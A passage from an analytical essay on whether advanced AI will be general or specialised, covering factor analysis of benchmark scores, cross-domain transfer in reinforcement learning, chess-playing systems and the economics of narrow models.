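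### Which fields could contain such solutions

The practical question is whether important fields contain solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly but people could not. Understanding a solution robustly means understanding it well enough to know that it would work in new conditions. It matters little if a superintelligence understands obscure number puzzles that people can't.

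Some fields limit how strange a good solution can be. A superhuman chess program still has to follow the rules of chess, and strong players can make sense of most of its moves. A good city design has to make sense to the city's residents. In other fields, the best answer may come only from trying every possibility, as with the endgame tables. Greater intelligence helps less there, because even a superintelligence couldn't search through every possible virus or machine.

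That leaves problems with enough structure for a superintelligence to understand but too much for a person to follow. Treatments for ageing are a plausible example, since researchers would have to predict side effects that might appear decades later. Suppose a treatment depends on 50 processes in the body, which form 1,225 pairs. If every pair interacts in its own way, nobody could keep them all in mind. But if the processes fall into ten groups of five that barely affect one another, each group has only ten pairs, and a scientist could study one group at a time. Whether people could understand the treatment would therefore depend as much on how the body works as on how clever they are.

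People may be able to understand a machine's solution that looks like magic once they learn the science behind it, even if that science is centuries ahead of their own. A bright person from the 16th century could probably learn how a nuclear bomb works after years of physics lessons. But that would take too long if they had to make a decision about the bomb that week.

Nobody has yet identified a solution that people definitely can't understand. Such a solution would be hard to recognise, because people's failure to understand it could just mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet.

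### Whether specialised systems would be harder to follow

An advantage of specialised systems is that their results usually belong to a field with human experts. A structural biologist can at least ask sensible questions about AlphaFold's predictions. A general system can combine ideas from fields that hardly anyone has studied together, as OpenAI's model did with Erdős's problem. The Riemann proof draws on analysis and several advanced areas of number theory, so even a good number theorist may need help with parts of it. One machine can therefore produce the kind of argument that Millgram worries about, in which the steps come from many fields and no human can judge them all.

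Yampolskiy also says that narrow AI in a restricted domain, such as noughts and crosses, is easy to explain. But noughts and crosses is easy to explain because the game is small. AlphaFold is also narrow, and it is not easy to explain.

Generality can also make a solution easier to follow, because explaining it well requires knowledge of the reader as well as the subject. AlphaFold can't describe its reasoning in words or compare a protein to something a lawyer already knows about, but a general language model can at least try. Claude helped to shorten its own Riemann proof, and Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI tools to write his guide. However, researchers have also taught grandmasters new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a specialised system, without a verbal explanation, by showing them example positions.

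Combining fields doesn't always require new concepts. OpenAI's October proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that mathematicians had already tried but never put together, according to the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Experts can divide such a proof among themselves, and each can explain the part they know to the others.

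An assembly of specialised systems could be the hardest kind of AI to follow. Each component might be as opaque as AlphaFold, and no single expert might understand how the components connect. Aguirre wants components to communicate in ways that people can understand, but in Millgram's reactor example the experts can read one another's conclusions and still can't judge them. People might need a general system to explain what the specialised ones had done.

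## Whether AI test scores show one underlying ability

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This may be because all the scores depend on a single general ability. If so, a company that improves this ability would get better results in every field, which would favour one general system. But scores would also rise together if companies worked on every skill at the same time.

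Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. He proposed that one hidden quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence, affected performance on all of them. Researchers now apply statistical methods developed from his work to AI test scores.

### Correlation and the general factor

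Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. To calculate it, researchers put both tests on the same scale by measuring how far each score is above or below that test's average, in units of that test's typical spread. They then multiply each test-taker's two rescaled scores and average the products.

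Suppose 20 AI models take two tests, and on each test ten models score one unit above average and ten score one unit below. If 18 models are on the same side of the average both times, multiplying each model's two distances from the average (+1 or −1) gives 1 for those 18 and −1 for the other two. The correlation between the tests is the average of these products, (18 − 2)/20, or 0.8.

With many tests, researchers look for one number per test-taker that captures as many of the differences between them as possible. They take a weighted sum of the scores and choose the relative weights that capture the most variation. This sum is the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the total variation is

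(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If K tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. The 1 is a test's own variation, and (K − 1)r is what it has in common with the others. For 12 tests that all correlate at 0.79, the share is (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%. The share also depends on the number of tests, since 12 unrelated tests give 1/12, or 8%, while two give 50%. In real data some pairs correlate more strongly than others, and using the average correlation in the formula then gives the smallest share the first component could have.

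When one dimension accounts for most of the differences across many tests, researchers call it a general factor, or g. In people, the largest dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. If it accounted for 50% across 12 tests, the average correlation between tests would be about 0.45. The pattern is very reliable. Different sets of tests rank people in almost the same order, and g helps to predict how well they do at school and at work.

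Almost everyone accepts that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but many doubt that a single mental capacity causes this. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. If there were 100 unrelated, equally important skills and each test used a random 80 of them, two tests would share about 64. Their scores would then have a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8, even if nobody had any general ability. Other psychologists think scores correlate because separate abilities help one another to develop.

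### How closely AI scores go together

AI models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's do. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on 12 tests across 591 language models. They thought the scores reflected achievement more than intelligence, because they saw little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied newer models using results that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, in subjects such as science, programming and paid professional work. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 tests.

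Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, averaging 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. This is slightly below the 81% from the formula because the 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the gaps between them. Zhu then generated random scores for the same number of models and tests to see how many components had more variation than chance could produce. The first component had as much variation as 9.53 average tests, far above the 1.79 that random data could produce. The second had 0.91, below the 1.57 for random data, so by this rule the 12 tests measure one dimension.

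Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose separate teams improve mathematics and office work at the same steady rate, and neither kind of work helps the other. Each model's score on a test then depends on its release date and on other causes that differ between the two tests. If T is the variation due to date and L is the variation due to everything else, the correlation is

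r = T / (T + L)

If T is 4 and L is 1, the two tests correlate at 0.8. The tests wouldn't correlate at all among models released on the same day.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns about this in its own data, where the median rank correlation between tests is 0.73. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. However, the correlations don't seem to come mainly from comparing similar tests, since the median is still 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, compared with 0.79 for tests in the same category.

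Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation along the main dimension. When Zhu removed the date trend from each test and repeated a factor analysis, which counts only the variation that tests have in common, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models and five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Among models of about the same age, those that do well on one test therefore still tend to do well on the others. The correction can't show how much of the date trend comes from a single improving ability, because it removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time.

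### What a single score misses

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one score, even though different models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model m has a capability C, that each test b has a difficulty D, and that the model's score on the test is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

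The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is 2 above a test's difficulty scores 88%, and one 2 below scores 12%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match the known results.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. For tests with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. A separate study measured how long a task each model could complete, based on the time people need for it, and the capability numbers correlated closely with those results. So one number is a useful summary, but Ho and colleagues admit that it can't fully describe what a model can do, and they chose this method because it was simple.

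The formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. This is probably because Anthropic and Google had focused on different skills.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern by a different method. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation in its data. Models scored high on a smaller component if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at advanced mathematics and understanding images. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

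The evidence for "Claudiness" is statistically weak, because the component was barely larger than one that random data might produce. Many models had also not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar models.

Zhu also tested whether one dimension is enough by hiding one of four tests of professional or computer-based work and predicting each model's result on it from the other 11 tests. A simple average of those 11 scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden results. Summarising the scores with three numbers, which roughly corresponded to practical work, academic knowledge and hard physics problems, raised this to 81%. Using three numbers also improved predictions of the other eight tests, so the extra information was not limited to professional work.

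The improvement is small and depends on the prediction method. Three numbers gave better predictions than the simple average with methods that add up weighted scores, but worse ones with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The random-data check had also supported only one dimension, so Zhu's choice of three was exploratory. Another study, of 29 models and 27 tasks, also found three dimensions, while one of 60 models and 44 tests found eight. The number depends partly on the rule a researcher uses to decide how many dimensions to keep.

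### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer thinks the general factor has passed its peak. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* he collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped them by period. The table shows his results for tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. It leaves out the earliest period, for which he had only three models.

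| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which use more computation to work through a problem before they answer. According to Krakauer, companies had once all taken the same approach, building larger networks and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they tried different designs and training methods, and their models began to have different strengths.

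The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this, because with only four models, a single unusual result could change the percentage a great deal. Krakauer says that he can't confirm a second dimension. The tests had also become too easy for the best models. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are small, and luck or errors in the questions can account for many of them. This lowers the correlations even if the models haven't become more specialised.

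His comparison of the two earlier periods is somewhat better. With a test of doctoral-level science added, the first component fell from 92% to 77%, but each figure comes from only seven models. When he analysed all 22 models with complete results on the original four tests, the first component was still 93%. Zhu also found a strong common dimension in 2026, long after reasoning models had become normal, though with different tests. These results don't suggest that general ability is splitting into specialisms.

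Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills. He subtracted the first component from the scores on five tests and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were now negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that, once the general factor is removed, a gain in one skill comes with a loss in another. If this were right, it would support Kevin Kelly's claim that nobody can build a mind that is best at everything.

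But subtracting the first component produces negative correlations automatically. If a pupil's marks are each compared with her own average, she can't be above it in every subject, so a high mark in French has to go with a low one somewhere else. For K tests that all correlate equally, the correlations that remain are exactly

−1 / (K − 1)

For five tests this is −0.25, almost the same as Krakauer's average. His negative correlations therefore don't show that skills compete.

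The differences between pairs may still be informative. After the subtraction, the correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and doctoral-level science, 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, and −0.80 between school arithmetic and doctoral-level science. Some models may well be relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures. A model can still improve at both, as most newer models have.

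### Comparing people with AI

A single capability score can't describe people and AI models together. The formula behind Epoch AI's index predicts that a test-taker with a higher capability will score higher on every test. But on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the best models get about 95%, while an educated person without specialist training gets about 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Many models have done much worse than that same person on some visual puzzles that are easy for people, so no single ranking can fit both results.

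A larger version of the index, fitted in late summer 2026, deals with this by estimating four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test has its own weights for the four abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

| Ability | Examples of tests | Best AI models compared with people |
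|---|---|---|
| Solving abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably better than average adults, but worse than experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Better than every group |
| Carrying out long tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Answering older sets of questions | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

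These comparisons are rough. The data contain only 6% of the possible scores, and the analysis reached a stable set of abilities only after the analysts added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, especially on long tasks. The puzzle comparison may also be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the human baseline on nearly every level of the newer ARC-AGI-3.

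Science tests that cover a whole subject also favour AI models over human experts. A chemist, for example, knows one part of chemistry well, while a model is trained on text about all of it. Outscoring a committee of experts on such a test is not the same as doing their research, though AI has since produced important research too.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and 10 standard tests. They also gave ten models versions of three psychological tests designed for people. One involves working out which shape completes a pattern, another involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones, and the third involves noticing when the rule for sorting cards has changed.

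The best models matched or beat people when the tests were in text, but did worse when they had to use pictures. GPT-5's score on the box task rose from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with the same information. People did better on the pattern test with pictures, getting 81% right, compared with about 44% in text. The human results for text came from only nine people, and companies have released much stronger models since. Even so, the box task suggests that GPT-5 could do the reasoning but had trouble getting the information from the pictures.

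This kind of weakness is compatible with a strong general factor because the general factor describes differences between the models. If every model scored 30% on a test of reading clocks and every person scored 95%, the test would show a large gap between people and AI. It would not affect the correlations among the models, since they would all have the same score. Also, none of Zhu's 12 tests use images. The only image test available had results for too few models, and requiring it would have cut the complete set from 96 configurations to 66 at most.

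### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

The abilities of the best general models are still uneven, even on questions that need no special knowledge. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 such questions in 20 categories and gave them to 18 models. For one question, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

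The questions come in groups of four close variants to measure whether a model is consistent. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they could give a right answer in every group. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. At the same rate, a job with 20 independent steps would go entirely right only 54% of the time.

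Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason longer helped much less with visual questions than with text questions, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong information.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would seem absurd to people. The results therefore show that strong models have surprising gaps, but not how often they fail at easy tasks in general. The gaps seem to be closing. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on these questions over the previous six months.

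Uneven performance across tasks doesn't show whether advanced AI will be one general system or many specialised ones. If a general model reads pictures poorly, a company could train it on more pictures or connect it to a specialised system that reads them more reliably.

### Systems that never take these tests

AlphaFold, chess engines and most software that reads medical scans can't answer a question about law or write a program, so none of these studies include them. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four tests, and it warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being excellent in their own field.

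Leaving these systems out greatly affects the correlations. Imagine a study of only three systems, one each for protein structures, chess and medical scans, where each scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other two. Every pair of tests would then have a correlation of −0.5. Someone who saw only this study would conclude that being good at one task makes a system bad at others. The real studies look at language models that companies built to do many things, and they find that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

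The correlations can't show whether a general system will beat a specialised one, because they only compare general models with one another. AlphaFold could remain far better at predicting complete protein structures even if scores on all 12 of Zhu's tests were perfectly correlated. The correlations can, however, show that companies have improved many skills within a single system without obvious losses elsewhere.

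### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to do different work for each one. Models still improve in all of them because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for the work.

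The history of AI includes both specialised and general systems. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas language models trained just to predict the next word in web text replaced much of the separate software for language tasks.

Test scores alone can't show whether AI has one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 20 in mathematics, law and programming, then one that scores 40 in all three, then one that scores 60. The company may have improved a single ability twice, or three separate teams may each have improved their own subject by 20 points each time. The nine scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic that researchers calculate from them will be too.

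If the company stopped working on law but continued with the other subjects, its law scores would keep rising in a deep world and stay where they were in a contingent world. Claudiness could be an accidental experiment of this kind. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

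Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last. But this fits both explanations. Anthropic may have trained its models more on mathematics, or improvements in other areas may have carried over. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how the company trained them.

Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one ability governed everything. OpenAI's targeted training for professional work is an example. Epoch AI considers such spending stronger evidence than Claudiness for a contingent world, but not decisive, because training for one industry might improve a model's work in others.

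If scores on a test of some very unusual skill correlated closely with the general factor, that would suggest a deep ability, since no developer would have paid to train that skill. It is hard to find a skill that is unusual for a model, because outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Researchers also tend to notice a new test when the best models do badly on it, which makes failures to generalise look more common than they are.

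The truth is probably somewhere between a deep world and a contingent one. In the earlier cost calculation for general and specialised systems, the shared part, S, makes up almost all of the cost in a deep world, while the part specific to each field, c, makes up most of it in a contingent world. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another measure the relative sizes of S and c much more directly than correlations between test scores can.

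AI models may score well on many different tests because companies train them in many skills, rather than because they have one underlying ability. Companies could still build a very general system this way, and Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to how many skills they can add to one model with enough data and computing power. But if money became scarce, companies would have to choose which skills to keep improving, and their systems might become more specialised.

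## Whether training in one domain helps in others, and what specialists cost

If training a model in one domain also improves it in others, the shared cost S in the earlier calculation is large, and developers can extend a general system cheaply. If it doesn't, they pay the separate cost c for every new domain, and a specialised system loses little from not being trained in the others.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

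Nearly all the recent experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model that has already learned from a large amount of text gets a problem and writes several attempts at it. A program marks each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. In the most common version, each attempt gets a weight,

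A = (R − m) / s

where R is its mark, m is the group's average mark and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the marks are. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same mark and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

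The program marks answers differently depending on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compare mathematical answers with stored ones and run computer code against tests. In science, where the same answer can be worded in many ways, they use a small language model as the judge. Reliable marking is hard in most other fields, so open research has concentrated on mathematics and programming.

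### Which domains help each other

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models trained in this way with their versions from before that training. The models had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 percentage points on average in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-heavy tests.

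Training in mathematics improved results in programming, and vice versa. Models trained only on programming improved on average by 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. But results varied widely between models. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 in programming and 24 elsewhere. So an average near zero may partly come from large gains and losses that cancel out.

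In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A different model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere after mathematics training. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy questions, so it can't have learned much about the subjects it was trained on.

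They think that mathematics and programming help each other because both follow fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question and a medical one have little in common. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when the training problems came from other domains. They hardly improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables or predicting what a program will do unless they were trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that models have already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in ordinary text, so almost any further training helps them use what they know. Logic puzzles are as rigidly structured as mathematics, so familiarity explains this result better than structure does.

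If familiarity is the reason, these experiments understate how much domains share. Most of the sharing would have happened earlier, when the model learned from text, and S would mainly be the cost of that stage.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that, for some pairs of domains, training in one lowered performance in the other. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from text but had little practice in following instructions.

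| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Logic puzzles | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Programming | 67.5% | 60.6% |
| An arithmetic game | Programming | 67.5% | 29.6% |
| Programming | Mathematics (MATH500) | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Logic puzzles | Mathematics (MATH500) | 56.4% | 68.4% |

Training on the arithmetic game, in which the model has to reach a target by using every given number once, cut its programming score by more than half. But a version of the model that had already been trained to follow instructions fell only from 72.9% to 70.5% after the same training. Li and colleagues found that the model trained on programming had picked up a rigid way of writing, so the marking software often couldn't find its answers to other questions. Some of the gains are probably superficial too. On one of the two puzzle tests, the untrained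 model scored 0.27%, and even programming training raised that to 31%, perhaps because the model had learned to present an answer properly.

Working habits may carry over more easily than subject knowledge. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, taught models to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems. On three tests that went beyond mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2%, against 44.7% for the standard version, and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0%, against 51.8%. Giving the standard 7-billion-parameter model the same tool without the training lowered its average to 38.7%. Problems in biology and engineering also sometimes require calculation, so it makes sense that a model could learn when to calculate from mathematics alone.

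Cheng and colleagues trained one model on a mix of problems from all six domains, and it matched or beat the models trained on one domain each. This is the most relevant result for the choice between general and specialised systems. They saw very little interference between domains, but six domains make only 15 pairs, and they note that interference might appear with more domains. The difficulty of the problems also mattered. When they kept only harder mathematics problems, the score on a difficult mathematics contest rose by 5.9 points and the score on an easy programming test fell by 9.2.

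### Newer and larger models

All of these were small models, and two studies from 2026 add detail at similar sizes. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training them on ordinary chat, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, but training with automatic right-or-wrong marking soon stopped improving open-ended answers. Broad training seems to help narrow skills more than the reverse, which is mildly encouraging for general systems.

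*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) confirms that training transfers much better from some domains than from others, and tries to predict which. Training in each domain moves the model's parameters in some direction, and the researchers measure how closely those directions agree, using the calculation Drexler suggested for matching jobs to services. A value of 1 means that two domains move the parameters in the same direction, and −1 means that they move them in opposite directions, as the two tasks did with a single parameter in the earlier example of interference. The training program then gives more time to domains whose directions agree more closely with those of the others.

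At much larger scales, the evidence comes from what companies choose to do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as the largest model in the experiments above. It uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. The developers first trained separate expert models for domains including mathematics, programming and agent work. They then trained a single model to imitate the experts. This model wrote its own answers, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards the experts'.

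DeepSeek therefore specialised during training and sold a general system at the end. The company presumably expected better results than from training on everything at once, which suggests that interference still matters in large models. Its choice also suggests that developers can avoid interference without giving customers a separate system for each field. A published experiment comparing the two methods at this size would be far better evidence than one company's choice.

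### Chess

Specialised systems have their clearest advantage in chess. In *When Smaller Models Win*, Rosenblat (2026) contrasts general language models that kept making illegal moves with Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer and beats any human. He points out that most of a language model's parameters are useless for chess. A year earlier, xAI's Grok 4 lost the final of a tournament between general models to OpenAI's o3 after repeatedly giving away its queen, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third*. Elon Musk said that his company had "spent almost no effort on chess".

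Stockfish differs from general language models in both design and narrowness, so small language models tuned for chess make a fairer comparison. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, which then played better than the leading open reasoning models. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, C1-4B, on chess puzzles. It solved 48.1% of the test puzzles, more than most general models but well below GPT-5's 76.7%.

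In October, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) went further in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* with QUEEN, a model that joins a chess-playing network to a small general language model that can explain its moves in words. They had each system play 32 games against chess programs of known strength and estimated its rating on the Lichess website's scale.

| Player | Kind | Rating |
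|---|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | Human | 2730 |
| QUEEN | Tuned for chess, about 4 billion parameters | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2071 |
| C1-4B | Tuned for chess puzzles | Lost all 32 games |

Ratings convert into expected scores. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. QUEEN is 496 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it should score about 95%. Thirty-two games give only a rough estimate, but the gap is too large to be luck. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when the paper appeared, however, and the comparison doesn't include it.

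C1-4B's defeats show how narrow systems can fail. It had practised positions in which one move is clearly best, and this didn't prepare it for whole games. QUEEN also relied heavily on its chess network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a plain list of where the pieces stood, the rating of an early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to the one they gave C1-4B. The general half of the system could describe chess but could hardly play it. QUEEN was weaker than both general models in the table at using chess concepts correctly in its explanations, although the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also grading its own explanations.

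Tuning a language model for chess can damage its other skills. *UniMaia* (2026) reports that a chess language model tuned to predict moves got good at playing requested openings but worse at following more general instructions.

Stockfish, an old-fashioned specialist, remains far ahead of them all and needs very little computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* describes how Nicholas Carlini got it to run on a 200 MHz PC from about 1995 with 64 megabytes of memory. With ten seconds a move, it reached a rating of about 3100, compared with about 2800 for Kasparov in his prime. Ratings of chess programs are approximate, and Tom's Hardware puts modern Stockfish at about 3300 while Hackaday's *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC* (2026) puts it at about 3700. Carlini had Claude rewrite the program for the old machine, so in this case a general system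 helped to improve a specialised one.

Chess suits specialised systems unusually well because it has features that few paid jobs share: the rules never change, a program can play millions of practice games, and everyone agrees on who won.

### Office tasks, proteins and robots

Rosenblat lists small models that beat general models at more ordinary work. A 4-billion-parameter model called LiteResearcher beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search tests, and another of the same size did better than the GPT-5 series in a few negotiations, such as bargaining over a salary. The general models in these comparisons are no longer the best available, so the small models may not beat current ones.

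By November 2026, OpenAI's general models had caught up with specialised ones on most protein tasks, but not on those AlphaFold does.

Robot control is harder to judge, because nobody has tested specialised and general systems on the same tasks. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In the same month, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

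The difference between the scores of 96 and 61 is meaningless because Google's robot did one kind of work with real parts in a demonstration, while the language models faced ten different tasks in a simulation. Luck alone could also move a score out of 100 episodes by nearly ten points in either direction. Google's system is also not a pure specialist, since the company developed its robotics models from the general Gemini models. A useful experiment would run tuned and untuned versions of one model on the same robot and tasks, including some tasks that the tuned version had never practised.

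### What a narrow model saves

C1-4B solved fewer chess puzzles than GPT-5, but GPT-5 used nearly 70 times as many tokens per answer (12,193 versus 178). Because C1-4B is so small, each of its tokens also costs much less to produce. A company could try C1-4B first and send only its failures to GPT-5, which would cut the average to about 6,500 tokens per puzzle. That works only if the company has a cheap way to tell which answers are wrong.

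Using a small model saves more money in some fields than in others. Sina's VibeThinker-3B, with 3 billion parameters, matches models 200 to 333 times its size on some mathematics and programming tests, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. It solved 123 of 128 problems in recent programming contests at the first attempt, but fell well behind on a science test that requires a lot of knowledge. Its developers conclude that logical reasoning uses a few patterns that fit in a small model, while facts take up more space. A model specialised in tax law may therefore need to be larger than one specialised in algebra, or need a good library to search.

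The running cost is only part of the calculation, because someone also has to build the narrow model. If building it costs F, and each query costs g with a general model and s with the narrow one, the narrow model pays for itself after

N = F / (g − s)

queries. With F at $9,000, g at 1 cent and s at a tenth of a cent, that takes a million queries. A large insurer might handle that many in a month, while a village surveyor never will.

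Falling prices make the general model more attractive. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If both prices in the example fell 13-fold, the narrow model would still cost a tenth as much per query, but it would save only 0.07 cents per query and would need 13 million queries to pay for itself. If a company spends six months building a specialist, most of the saving may be gone by the time the model is ready. Rosenblat notes that some unspecialised models that fit on a single consumer graphics card already outrank top models from a few months ago.

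Several things work in the other direction. Lower prices encourage people to make more queries, and a company with harder problems may keep paying for the newest general model instead of waiting for prices to fall. Building specialists is also getting cheaper. A technique called LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters (16.8 million in total), a typical add-on has about 65,000 parameters, or 0.4% as many. A supplier can keep one base model running and attach a different add-on for each customer.

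Narrow models have advantages besides price. A developer who runs the model can stop it from producing any illegal chess moves, which is hard to do through a chatbot company's interface. Rosenblat also reports that Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla advises companies to start with the most capable general model while they work out what they need, then consider a narrower one.

### The cost of handing work over

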